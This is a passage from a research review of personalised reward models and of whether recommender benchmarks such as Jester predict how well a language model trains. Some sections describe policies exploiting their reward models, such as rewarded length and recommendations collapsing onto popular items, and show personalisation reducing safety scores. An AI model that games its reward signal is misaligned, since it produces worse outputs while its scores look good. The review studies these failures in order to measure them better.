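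Most of that advantage came from the part CoPL borrowed from recommender systems. When the researchers replaced the network's user descriptions with ones the reward model learned directly, accuracy with four groups fell from 62.6% to 56.8%, close to the pooled model's 56.2%. Removing the add-on modules lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Chen and colleagues built their users from TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries for each post. In the version they used, most users prefer the longer summary and a minority prefer the shorter one. PAL was 92.8% accurate for users in the training data, compared with 58.9% for a single model trained on everyone. Once a model has learned that length matters, it needs very few judgments to tell which group someone belongs to.

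*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which the data don't record who made each judgment. Its method sorts rankings into clusters with similar preferences and fits a separate model to each cluster. Short rankings may not contain enough information for this. Suppose half of all people rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. Comparisons of A with B and of C with D both split evenly, and everybody prefers A and B to C and D. The results would be the same if half ranked the answers A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Anonymous comparisons of two answers can't distinguish these cases, because they don't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

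MoPLEx avoids this by generating extra answers and placing them at the bottom of each ranking. On UltraFeedback, where the four scores served as four clusters, it assigned 71% of rankings to the correct cluster. Three earlier methods that infer clusters from pairs assigned about 27% correctly, and random guessing would give 25%. MoPLEx also ordered pairs of answers with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for a standard single model. A version of MoPLEx that used one model for everybody reached 65.5%, so separating the clusters accounts for only about 10 of the 17 points. Li and colleagues had also selected prompts on which the four scores produced different rankings.

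The table below shows how much the gain varies depending on how researchers construct the users. The accuracies are for users in the training data, except for MoPLEx's, which are for rankings assigned to each cluster.

| Method | What distinguishes the users | Pooled model | Method's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Helpfulness or honesty, disputed pairs only | 49.8% | 74.8% | 25 |
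| VPL | Four UltraFeedback scores | 53.5% | 61.5% | 8 |
| CoPL | Helpfulness or honesty, all pairs | 61.8% | 63.8% | 2 |
| CoPL | Four UltraFeedback scores | 56.2% | 62.6% | 6 |
| PAL | Longer or shorter summaries | 58.9% | 92.8% | 34 |
| MoPLEx | Four UltraFeedback scores | 58.2% | 75.0% | 17 |
| MoPLEx | 12 synthetic demographic profiles | 57.7% | 76.4% | 19 |

### The cost of reading new answers

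CoPL's results also separate two tasks that tests on Jester usually combine, and show that learning people's tastes was much easier than recognising those tastes in unfamiliar text. When the answers were already in the network, it predicted 85% of held-out choices with two groups of users and 90% with four. The language model that used the network's user descriptions to judge new answers was right only 62% to 64% of the time.

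Even complete information about the users did not help much. *CoPL* also trained a separate model for each group, using that group's preferences on every pair in the training set. These models were 64.5% accurate with two groups and 61.5% with four, although the users never made mistakes. The paper suggests that its language models may be too small, at two billion and seven billion parameters, to detect subtle differences in style.

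*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied style preferences in which correctness does not distinguish the answers, found a similar weakness in stronger reward models. The best of 24 models chose correctly in 70% of pairs, but only 49% of the time when it had to pick the best of several answers. Reasoning tasks were the hardest. The best model that gives each answer one score was 66% accurate on them, about 7 points lower than on chat and safety. *RMGAP* attributes this to mathematical derivations and code explanations, which leave less room for differences in style.

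The high accuracy of CoPL's network on answers it already contained also depended on overlap between users. With 10,000 users making eight judgments each, about three users judged each pair on average. PRISM has no such overlap, so the network could not link PRISM's participants.

### Real people

Bose and colleagues tested four models on both simulated users and people, which allows a comparison under similar conditions. The simulated users came from PersonalLLM, and the human choices came from 40 workers in TL;DR and 1,286 participants in PRISM. In each case, half the people supplied training data and the other half were new to the model. To estimate the new people's tastes, the models used 50 comparisons from each TL;DR worker and an average of fewer than four from each PRISM participant. The accuracies below are averages for the two halves.

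| Judges | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe | LoRe's gain over pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 86.4% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 93.8% | 7.4 |
| Simulated, moderately diverse | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 94.1% | 6.6 |
| Simulated, nearly uniform | 93.2% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 96.0% | 2.8 |
| TL;DR workers, 100 training comparisons each | 60.0% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 5.6 |
| TL;DR workers, 150 training comparisons each | 63.7% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% | 2.8 |
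| PRISM participants | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% | 8.5 |

LoRe's gain in percentage points is no smaller for real people than for simulated users, but it is smaller as a share of the pooled model's errors. LoRe removed 41% to 54% of those errors for simulated users and 8% to 23% for real people. Noise could account for some of this difference. If the accuracy ceiling for people were 80%, as the small repeat test with personalised answers suggested, LoRe would have removed about half of the avoidable errors on PRISM and 17% to 28% on TL;DR.

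LoRe's advantage over the pooled model on TL;DR halved when each worker in the training data supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. The extra data raised the pooled model's accuracy by 3.7 points and LoRe's by 0.9. Each worker had about 2,000 comparisons available for training, so the experiment used less than a tenth of them. LoRe's advantage might therefore be even smaller for a laboratory that used them all.

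The PRISM result is more surprising because fewer than four comparisons from each new user raised accuracy from 61% to 71%, while Higashi's joke model gained roughly two points from 50 ratings per person. People's views on PRISM's controversial topics may be easier to infer from a few choices than their tastes in jokes. Part of the gain could also come from LoRe learning better features for everyone. Giving all users the same average weights would show how much accuracy remains without personalisation. LoRe's accuracy for new users did rise with the number of comparisons they supplied, so at least some of the gain seems to come from personalisation.

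The contrast between constructed users and people is much sharper for PAL. On TL;DR, PAL beat the single model by 34 points when a rule about length determined the preferences. With the actual workers' choices, it beat the pooled model by 4.5 points in the smaller test and 0.4 in the larger one. The comparison is imperfect because different researchers ran the tests, with different amounts of data and different pooled models. But the summaries came from the same collection, and a gap of about 30 points is hard to attribute to those differences alone.

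Chen and colleagues observed something similar with pictures. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images, PAL was 2.5 points more accurate than the best existing model. It could beat that model even with a single ideal point shared by all users, which cannot represent differences in taste. The researchers then added red or blue filters to some of the images and created two groups of users, one preferring red and the other blue. In the strongest version of this change, PAL scored 95.2% and a pooled model scored 75.4%. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions make real annotators' choices uniform.

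### Eight methods on three datasets

The studies so far mostly tested a new method that their own researchers had devised. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight existing approaches and did not promote one of their own. They began by measuring how much the users in each dataset disagree:

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6 constructed personas | 5 workers | 8 reward models |
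| Samples | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often each user agrees with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

The P-SOUPS personas are designed to have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The only people in the study are the five TL;DR workers who made the most judgments, and they agree with each other far more than the personas do.

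The last row gives the accuracy that a perfect pooled model would have for each user. Personalisation could therefore add at most 13 to 19 points for the TL;DR workers, and less if their choices are inconsistent. For the P-SOUPS personas, it could add 41 to 49 points. Dong, Hu and colleagues call the difference between a pooled model's accuracy and the users' own consistency the "room for personalization". Simulated judges are perfectly consistent. The researchers did not measure the workers' consistency, but they doubt that people's consistency exceeds 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

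The methods included a pooled reward model, a separate model for each user, and a single model that receives the user's ID in the prompt. The study also tested personalised reward modelling, which learns a list of numbers for each user while also training on everyone's shared preferences. Other methods were VPL, a retrieval method that shows a language model the user's three most relevant past choices, and group preference optimisation, which trains an add-on module to predict a user's preferences from a few examples. Most tests used Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023.

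Where users strongly disagreed, the methods' accuracies differed by up to 36%. A gap of that size is possible on P-SOUPS because a pooled model can't exceed 59% for any persona, while a personalised one could in principle reach 100%. On TL;DR, all the methods except retrieval performed about equally well. This agrees with the decline in LoRe's gain as the workers supplied more data, although LoRe's test included 40 workers rather than five.

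Personalised reward modelling was the most accurate method on all three datasets, beating the second-best method, separate models for each user, by up to 6%. Retrieval was the least accurate, close to random guessing. Dong, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small language model's limited ability to learn from examples in its prompt, so the retrieval result may not apply to current models.

The method with the highest average accuracy was not the best for every user. One of the eight reward models that act as users in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to predict this user's preferences, personalised reward modelling partly succeeded, and a separate model for this user fully succeeded. A laboratory that compared only average accuracies would have chosen a method that served this user less well, because a loss for one user in eight hardly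 affects the average.

Personalisation also reduced safety. The researchers took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by up to 20%. The drop occurred with PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, the datasets where personalisation most improved predictions. With TL;DR, both RewardBench scores and prediction accuracy stayed about the same. Joke and film ratings have no equivalent of RewardBench, so testing on them could not have revealed the problem. The experiment tested only the reward models, not language models trained with them.

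### Whether rankings hold between datasets

One method won on all three datasets, which suggests that rankings can be stable, but other studies of the same approach qualify this. *CoPL* tested two versions of it, and both scored within two points of the pooled model for users in the training data. Chen and colleagues tested a related version that trains the language model directly. It was 91% accurate for users in the training data but only 55% accurate for new users, no better than a model without personalisation.

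The amount of data is a likely reason, because the approach has to learn a separate description of each user. Dong, Hu and colleagues had many thousands of samples for a handful of users, whereas CoPL's users supplied eight or 16 judgments each. The approach also has no built-in way to describe a new user. When Dong, Hu and colleagues gave their models 30 to 300 comparisons from new users, group preference optimisation performed best, although it had failed to learn the personas' conflicting tastes on P-SOUPS.

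In Bose and colleagues' results, LoRe comes first in every row of the table, but PAL comes last with all three groups of simulated users and second in all three tests with people. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, though their direction is consistent. Someone relying on the simulated users would have chosen a pooled model over PAL, although PAL was more accurate on average for people. For new PRISM participants, however, the pooled model was more accurate, with 61% against 59%.

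Results also depend on who runs the test. LoRe, CoPL, PAL and MoPLEx each came first in the papers that introduced them, but VPL and PAL did much worse when other researchers tested them. Researchers know their own method best and may choose data that suit it.

Rankings of methods on language-model data change with the number of judgments per person, whether the users are new, and whether they are real people. A ranking from Jester would have to hold across all of these changes, as well as the move from jokes to answers. In Higashi's tests on jokes, a plain collaborative filter beat a model with a few shared tastes. Anyone relying on that result might have dismissed LoRe, even though the plain filter can't score new answers.

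### Similar users on both kinds of data

Separate studies have tested one simple method, predicting a person's preferences from those of similar people, on joke ratings and on language-model comparisons. In Goldberg and colleagues' tests on jokes, predictions based on 80 similar visitors were more accurate than the average rating, but predictions based on only the most similar visitor were not. On PersonalLLM, Dong, Hu and colleagues applied the reward model of the most similar existing user to each new user, which worked only slightly better than the pooled model.

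CoPL's results for new users match the other half of the joke result. With four groups, the pooled model was 55.7% accurate. Averaging the descriptions of users who had preferred some of the same answers raised this to 59.9%, and giving more weight to the closest matches raised it to 61.6%. For both jokes and answers, combining many similar people worked better than relying on one. The reasons may differ, since the reward models in PersonalLLM are perfectly consistent, unlike Jester's visitors, but there are so few of them that even the closest match may have quite different preferences. CoPL's 10,000 users had only four sets of preferences between them, so every new user had thousands of exact matches, which no Jester visitor or annotator could expect.

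## Whether a more accurate predictor trains a better language model

Personalised methods such as LoRe can predict people's choices a few percentage points better than a pooled model. For a laboratory, that gain is worth pursuing only if a language model trained on the better predictions also gives better answers, which it may not do even when the accuracy figures are correct.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

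Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | True quality | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each model orders five of the six pairs correctly, so both are 83% accurate. Model 1 swaps the top two answers, and model 2 swaps the bottom two. A policy that maximises model 1's scores will learn to write B, which is less than half as good as A, while a policy that maximises model 2's scores will learn to write A.

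Training can also lead the policy to answers outside the test set. Suppose it starts writing a fifth answer that is longer and worse than the other four. If model 2 has learned to reward length, it may give this answer a 5, and the policy will learn to write it. Model 2's accuracy on the original four answers will still be 83%. This effect is called over-optimisation. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 paper on it by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton.

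Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which measures of a language model follow from preference data alone. They set two conditions for a measure that compares a model with a rival. First, if the model always gives one answer and its rival always gives another, the measure must rise with the chance that people prefer the model's answer. Second, the measure must weight each comparison by how often the prompt comes up and how often the model and its rival write those answers. They prove that the only measures that meet both conditions are the win rate, which is the chance that people prefer the model's answer to the rival's, and variants that rescale each probability before averaging. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second condition because the model may rarely write the answers in those pairs.

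Their experiments also showed that methods which directly optimise the win rate do worse than the theory suggests. How well the optimisation went predicted the results better than the choice of objective did. So a reward model may be hard to train against even when it has the right objective.

### How far apart the scores are

One cause of such difficulty is a reward model that gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers the policy is likely to give to a prompt. Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often, and the first is better. If one reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is 0.0001. Both models rank the pair correctly, but the second provides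 a much weaker signal for changing the policy.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The same bound applies to the true quality of the answers. In the example, the second model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, which makes the minimum time about 12 times longer if everything else is equal. Scaling up every score would increase the variance, but developers usually put reward models on a common scale first. If most of that scale separates sensible answers from gibberish, the scores of sensible answers can differ only a little.

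A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that orders almost every pair of answers wrongly can train it quickly if it scores one good answer much higher than all the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual answers but similar scores to another's. The proofs of these results use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with real language models.

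In the main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of answer pairs: those written by the starting policy and those from UltraFeedback, written by other language models. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The last column of the table ranks the six by how much training with each one raised true quality after one pass through the prompts. This ranking is inferred from the published rank correlations, which fit only one order.

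| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers | Reward variance | Rank as a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 | 3 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 | 2 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 | 1 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 | 4 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 | 6 |
| Squeezed ArmoRM scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 | 5 |

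Of the five trained reward models, the one most accurate on UltraFeedback's answers improved the policy's true quality the least. Across all six reward models, the improvement had a correlation of −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.83 with reward variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

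The sixth model, which nobody would use in practice, makes accuracy look like a worse predictor of improvement than it is. Without that model, the rank correlation with improvement is 0.6 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.3 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. But among the five trained models, reward variance rises and falls with accuracy on the policy's answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

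Accuracy matters more as training goes on. In the first couple of passes, a trained reward model could improve the policy faster than ArmoRM's scores did. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner with the trained models than with ArmoRM's scores, and sometimes fell. With a more accurate reward model, the policy also tended to reach a given quality with less change.

In a second experiment with four publicly available reward models and several starting policies, the best reward model depended on the starting policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in true quality.

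### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

Lin and colleagues provide evidence that accuracy helps when researchers measure it on the right data. They compared ordinary reward models with the scores implied by direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. These scores measure how much more likely the policy has become to write a given answer after training.

On new pairs from the training dataset, the ordinary reward model and the implied scores were about equally accurate, with the reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the reward model was more accurate in 95% of experiments, by an average of about three percentage points. The researchers then used each to label new answers for two more rounds of training, starting from the same small model. The trained policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward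 model and to 11.1% with the implied scores.

The two would have scored about the same on a test of familiar data. This was one comparison with one policy, so it can't establish how much each point of accuracy improves the trained policy. But together with Razin and colleagues' results, it suggests that a laboratory should test reward models on answers from the policy it plans to train. Accuracy on Jester is measured on data less like those answers than the test data in either study.

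### Benchmark scores and trained policies

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured the link across many more reward models. For most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. They compared the scores with how well the reward models performed in two uses.

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model chooses one, with no further training. With 16 answers per prompt and 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a 0.87 correlation with performance on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar link for coding and mathematics. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, because it only has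 to put the best answer first and the sizes of the score differences don't matter.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for RLHF, starting each time from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. That policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before RLHF. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tasks, so its scores are not comparable with those after RLHF.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after RLHF |
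|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained only on data with different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine matched reward models differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the scores of the policies trained with them differed by at most 1.2 points. The best policy was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers, but it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

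The correlation between benchmark score and RLHF result can therefore be positive or negative. It is 0.72 when calculated from the published scores for all 17 reward models, and −0.72 when the three trained on reversed preferences are excluded. For the same 14 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 sampling result is 0.66. The negative RLHF correlation comes mostly from the reward models built on Llama, which were accurate but did not suit the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

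They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a successful reward model to their own policy instead of using the finished model. That advice assumes method transfer, meaning that a good recipe stays good when the starting model and prompts change. A recipe chosen on Jester would have to remain effective across a much larger change.

The flat results for the nine matched models suggest that once a reward model is reasonably good, a few more points of accuracy may not improve the language model trained with it. But most of the tasks in this study have answers that are right or wrong for everybody. A personalised reward model is meant to improve answers on which people disagree, and such an improvement would barely change an average over mathematics and coding tasks.

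### What comparisons can't teach a policy

A reward model could predict every comparison correctly and still train a poor policy, because comparisons don't record how strong a preference is. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that this is a problem even when everyone agrees.

In their theory, training teaches a language model which of its existing strategies to use for which questions. The model can't always tell in advance which strategy a question needs, so it has to use one strategy for a whole group of questions. The numbers below fit an example of theirs with three strategies and three questions that look alike to the model:

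| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

C has the highest total but is not the best on any question. A beats each of B and C on two of the three questions, so standard RLHF favours A. With ratings instead of comparisons, the totals would show that C is better.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no training algorithm that sees only comparisons can avoid this problem in general. For any such algorithm and any pretrained model, there is some goal for which the best achievable policy is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

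Mistakes can help, because under the Bradley-Terry model, how often people make each choice shows how strong the preference is. But developers can't easily check that real errors follow this model, and the limit applies again under a slightly different one. Collecting a small number of ratings is a more dependable solution. In an election-like version of the problem, the number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

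The researchers think this limit affects reasoning most. A model that stops to recheck its work resembles strategy C, since it wastes effort on easy questions but avoids failure on hard ones. For each of 50 questions from mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, they paired a direct correct answer with a correct answer that backtracked. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Human annotators might choose differently, and a laboratory could instruct them to reward rechecking if it knew beforehand that rechecking was useful.

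A method that trains a good joke recommender from Jester's ratings could therefore train a worse policy from comparisons, even if it predicted the ratings and the comparisons equally well.

### A recommender trained on collaborative-filtering scores

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* tests policy transfer with the kind of model that researchers use on rating matrices. Its data are purchase histories for beauty products and sports goods from public Amazon review data, rather than ratings from Jester or MovieLens. The policy, the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, reads up to 20 products from a person's history and names the products likely to come next, but does not hold conversations.

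The researchers first trained the policy to continue real histories, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward was the score from SASRec, the order-based recommender in Grishina and colleagues' rankings. The hit rate is the share of test users whose actual next product appeared among the policy's ten recommendations. On beauty products, it fell from 0.0851 to 0.0843, or about 13 fewer hits among 15,750 users. But the number of different products that the policy ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. On sports goods, that count fell from 840 to 169, and the hit rate fell from 0.0473 to 0.0418.

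When SASRec ranked the beauty catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different products first. Training on random rewards left the number of different products ranked first almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone was not enough to cause the collapse.

The explanation lies in what the scores are made of. The researchers split each score into two parts:

score for user u and item i = average score of item i + personal remainder

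They estimated each item's average score by scoring it for 4,000 histories. Suppose a popular shampoo averages 5 and a beard oil averages 2. For someone who buys a lot of beard products, SASRec gives the shampoo 4.5 and the oil 4. The shampoo has the higher score, but subtracting each item's average leaves −0.5 for the shampoo and 2 for the oil, so the oil then ranks higher.

Training on the averages alone reduced the number of different beauty products ranked first to 32. Training on the remainders alone, which amounts to subtracting the average from the reward, raised it to 1,830, well above the starting point. Dividing each remainder by the item's typical spread raised it further, to 1,915. On sports goods, subtracting the average raised the number from 169 to 699, and also dividing by the spread raised it to 1,652. Making the Kullback-Leibler penalty ten times stronger, a standard defence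 against over-optimisation, raised the number for beauty products only from 837 to 847.

Subtracting the average lowered the hit rate on beauty products from 0.0843 to 0.0813 but raised it on sports goods from 0.0418 to 0.0433. It raised the hit rate on both catalogues when the policy named each product with a single dedicated token. The change was larger for people whose next purchase was only moderately popular. For them, training on the full scores cut the hit rate on beauty products from 0.0346 to 0.0315, and subtracting the average raised it to 0.0392.

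The researchers also repeated the training with three other collaborative-filtering models, so their results can be used to check directly whether a better predictor trains a better policy. For each model, the table compares the hit rate when the model ranks the catalogue itself with the hit rate of the policy trained on its uncorrected scores.

| Source of the reward | Own hit rate, beauty | Policy's hit rate, beauty | Own hit rate, sports | Policy's hit rate, sports |
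|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.0695 | 0.0843 | 0.0381 | 0.0418 |
| GRU4Rec | 0.0613 | 0.0864 | 0.0321 | 0.0434 |
| Two-tower model | 0.0670 | 0.0769 | 0.0401 | 0.0475 |
| Click-prediction model | 0.0370 | 0.0702 | 0.0243 | 0.0352 |
| Policy before this training | – | 0.0851 | – | 0.0473 |

The least accurate predictor trained the worst policy on both catalogues. Among the other three, accuracy did not reliably indicate which predictor would train the better policy. GRU4Rec was less accurate than SASRec on both catalogues but trained a more accurate policy on both. When the two-tower model ranked the beauty catalogue itself, it gave the most varied recommendations, with 4,728 different products in first place, but its policy put only 502 first. These results resemble those of Malik and colleagues' experiments, where very poor reward models did harm and differences between decent ones predicted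 little.

A laboratory could calculate the same two parts, the average and the remainder, for a chat assistant by using a personalised reward model to score each answer for many annotators. But training the assistant on the remainder alone would be a mistake. A correct answer that everybody prefers has a high average and a remainder close to zero, so subtracting the average would remove most of the reward for being correct. An assistant needs the average as part of its reward, though a recommender of beauty products may not.

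### Past choices and live results

All the hit rates above were measured offline, by comparing recommendations with products people had already chosen. No customer saw the recommendations. A recommendation counts as a miss if the person would have loved the product but never came across it, and as a hit if the person was about to buy it anyway, although a shop would gain nothing from suggesting it. Offline accuracy can therefore rise without making a live service more useful. To find out whether a more accurate method is also more useful, a company has to show each method's recommendations to randomly chosen customers and compare what they do.

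Tests on MovieLens have the same weakness. Its users mostly chose which films to rate, so the ratings can't show how they would have reacted to unrated films that a new method suggests. Developers of language models can avoid this problem more easily, because they can ask annotators to judge the trained policy's new answers and calculate a win rate from those judgments.

### A bias that moved from jobs to films

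Higher accuracy can also make a policy worse if the labels are biased. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested this with a language model that recommends one of two jobs to a person. Women hold at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

The researchers started with preferences between the two recommendations and reversed a growing share of those that went against the gender stereotype. At the highest setting, every label favoured the stereotypical job. They trained five ordinary reward models on these labels, used each to select answers for 2,000 job prompts, and then trained policies to imitate the selected answers.

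Policies trained on more biased labels made more biased recommendations for new job cases. The bias also appeared when they recommended films, although the biased labels concerned only jobs. To test this, the researchers used MovieLens 1M to find the 100 films that men had rated higher than women by the widest margin, and 100 for which the reverse was true. They paired films from the two lists and asked the policies which one to recommend to a friend with a man's or a woman's name. The more biased the job labels had been, the more often the policy chose the film that people of the friend's gender had rated higher.

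A different kind of reward model, which added up scores on 89 written criteria, passed on much less of the bias. One criterion measured whether an answer treated people differently because of their demographic group, but none recorded which group benefited, so the model had little way to learn to favour the stereotype. It would presumably have predicted the most biased labels less accurately than an ordinary reward model, but it trained a fairer policy.

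The experiment shows that a tendency learned in one domain can affect a language model's behaviour in another. It doesn't show transfer from ratings to conversation, because the ratings were used only to build the test, both tasks involved giving a recommendation, and the policies were trained on selected answers rather than through reinforcement learning.

In the film test, accuracy also conflicts with fairness. Men in MovieLens tended to give higher ratings to the films on the men's list, and women to those on the women's list. A preference model that guessed people's taste from their gender would therefore probably predict held-out MovieLens ratings more accurately, but Gaebler and colleagues consider the same behaviour a fault in a chat assistant.

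## A study that could settle the question

A direct test would compare the same preference models, under equal conditions, on joke and movie ratings and on judgments of a language model's answers. The study proposed below would do this using existing designs and, where possible, public data. Part one tests method transfer, and part two looks for the cause if methods fail to transfer. Parts three and four test predictor transfer and policy transfer.

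### Data that already exist

Parts one and two can start with public collections that show who made each judgment.

| Collection | Identifies judges | Several people judged the same item | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jester | Yes | Yes | Parts one and two |
| MovieLens | Yes | Yes, for popular films | Parts one and two |
| PRISM | Yes | No | Part one |
| Community Alignment | Yes | At least 10 people for 2,582 prompts | Parts one, two and four |
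| MultiPref | Yes | Four people per pair | Parts one and two |
| TL;DR | Yes | For some pairs | Part one |
| HH | No | No | None |

The choice of MovieLens release matters because every release except Full Latest leaves out people with fewer than 20 ratings, as Winter (2025) explains in *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*. That rule can exclude up to 42% of users while keeping about 95% of the ratings. Applied to PRISM, it would exclude at least half of the participants, whose median is 19 comparisons. In Winter's tests, traditional algorithms scored higher on data without the less active users, but most of this advantage disappeared when the test included everyone.

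Even the complete release is biased. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) argues that the way the site collects ratings favours certain models, so a method's success on MovieLens is weak evidence that it works elsewhere. The study therefore needs to use Jester as well.

Community Alignment is the largest of the human feedback collections, but Zhang and colleagues report that 66% of its comparisons are not in English, so an English-only study would keep about 79,000 comparisons.

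No public dataset appears to contain the same people's judgments of jokes, movies and language model answers, or planned repeats of those judgments. Part three therefore needs new participants.

### Part one: whether the same methods win

Researchers would fit about 20 methods to the six usable collections and rank the methods on each collection by held-out accuracy. They could start with the eight approaches that Dong, Hu and colleagues compared and add LoRe, PAL, CoPL and several recommender methods. All methods that use text would use the same frozen language model, so that none ranks higher because of a better language model. Some collaborative filters identify items only by number, so researchers could test them only where several people judged the same items.

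The methods must be tuned equally, because a carefully tuned method can beat a better one left on its default settings. Grishina and colleagues tried up to 200 settings for each algorithm on each dataset, searched the same range on every dataset, and averaged the test results over ten random seeds. They had to stop some slow algorithms early, which may have lowered those algorithms' rankings by a few places. Making 200 attempts for each of 20 methods on six collections would require 24,000 fits, which is feasible only if each method trains a small component on top of the frozen language model.

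Comparing rankings instead of accuracies avoids the problem that each collection has its own accuracy ceiling. Rankings can also be more stable, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) shows with ImageNet, a test of image recognition. On a re-created version of ImageNet, models did 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. The paper also describes a case of method transfer, though between two tasks of the same kind. Six learning algorithms made similar gains when researchers retrained them on a different image collection.

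Proxy tests can also fail within a single field. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) checked which tests of ten language models predict how well the models fix real software problems after further training. The standard short-program tests HumanEval and MBPP had rank correlations of −0.39 and 0.09 with the later results. Tests built from records of agents working on realistic software tasks had correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. A joke collection resembles a chat assistant's work less than HumanEval resembles software repair.

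### The control for part one

A correlation between the Jester and PRISM rankings means little by itself, because the ranking of methods also varies between language-model datasets. If the PRISM and Community Alignment rankings correlate at only 0.5, there is no reason to expect a higher correlation between Jester and PRISM. The control is the average correlation over the six pairs of the four language-model datasets. The researchers would compare it with the average of the eight correlations between a rating dataset and a language-model dataset.

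For a fair comparison, the study must cut all the collections to the same size, because Jester's larger sample would otherwise make its ranking less noisy. *BenchBrowser* (2026) takes this precaution when it compares test questions from different sources. It also compares samples from the target test with each other, which shows how much agreement is possible with so few questions.

The study could do the same by splitting each collection's people into two random groups and ranking the methods on each group. Suppose the two groups' rankings correlate at 0.9 for Jester and 0.6 for PRISM. Even if the true ranking of methods were the same in both collections, the expected correlation between the Jester and PRISM rankings would be only about √(0.9 × 0.6), or 0.73. More datasets would reduce the noise. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from tables containing text, estimates that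 two independent sets of 54 datasets would rank 93% of model pairs the same way.

### How many methods part one needs

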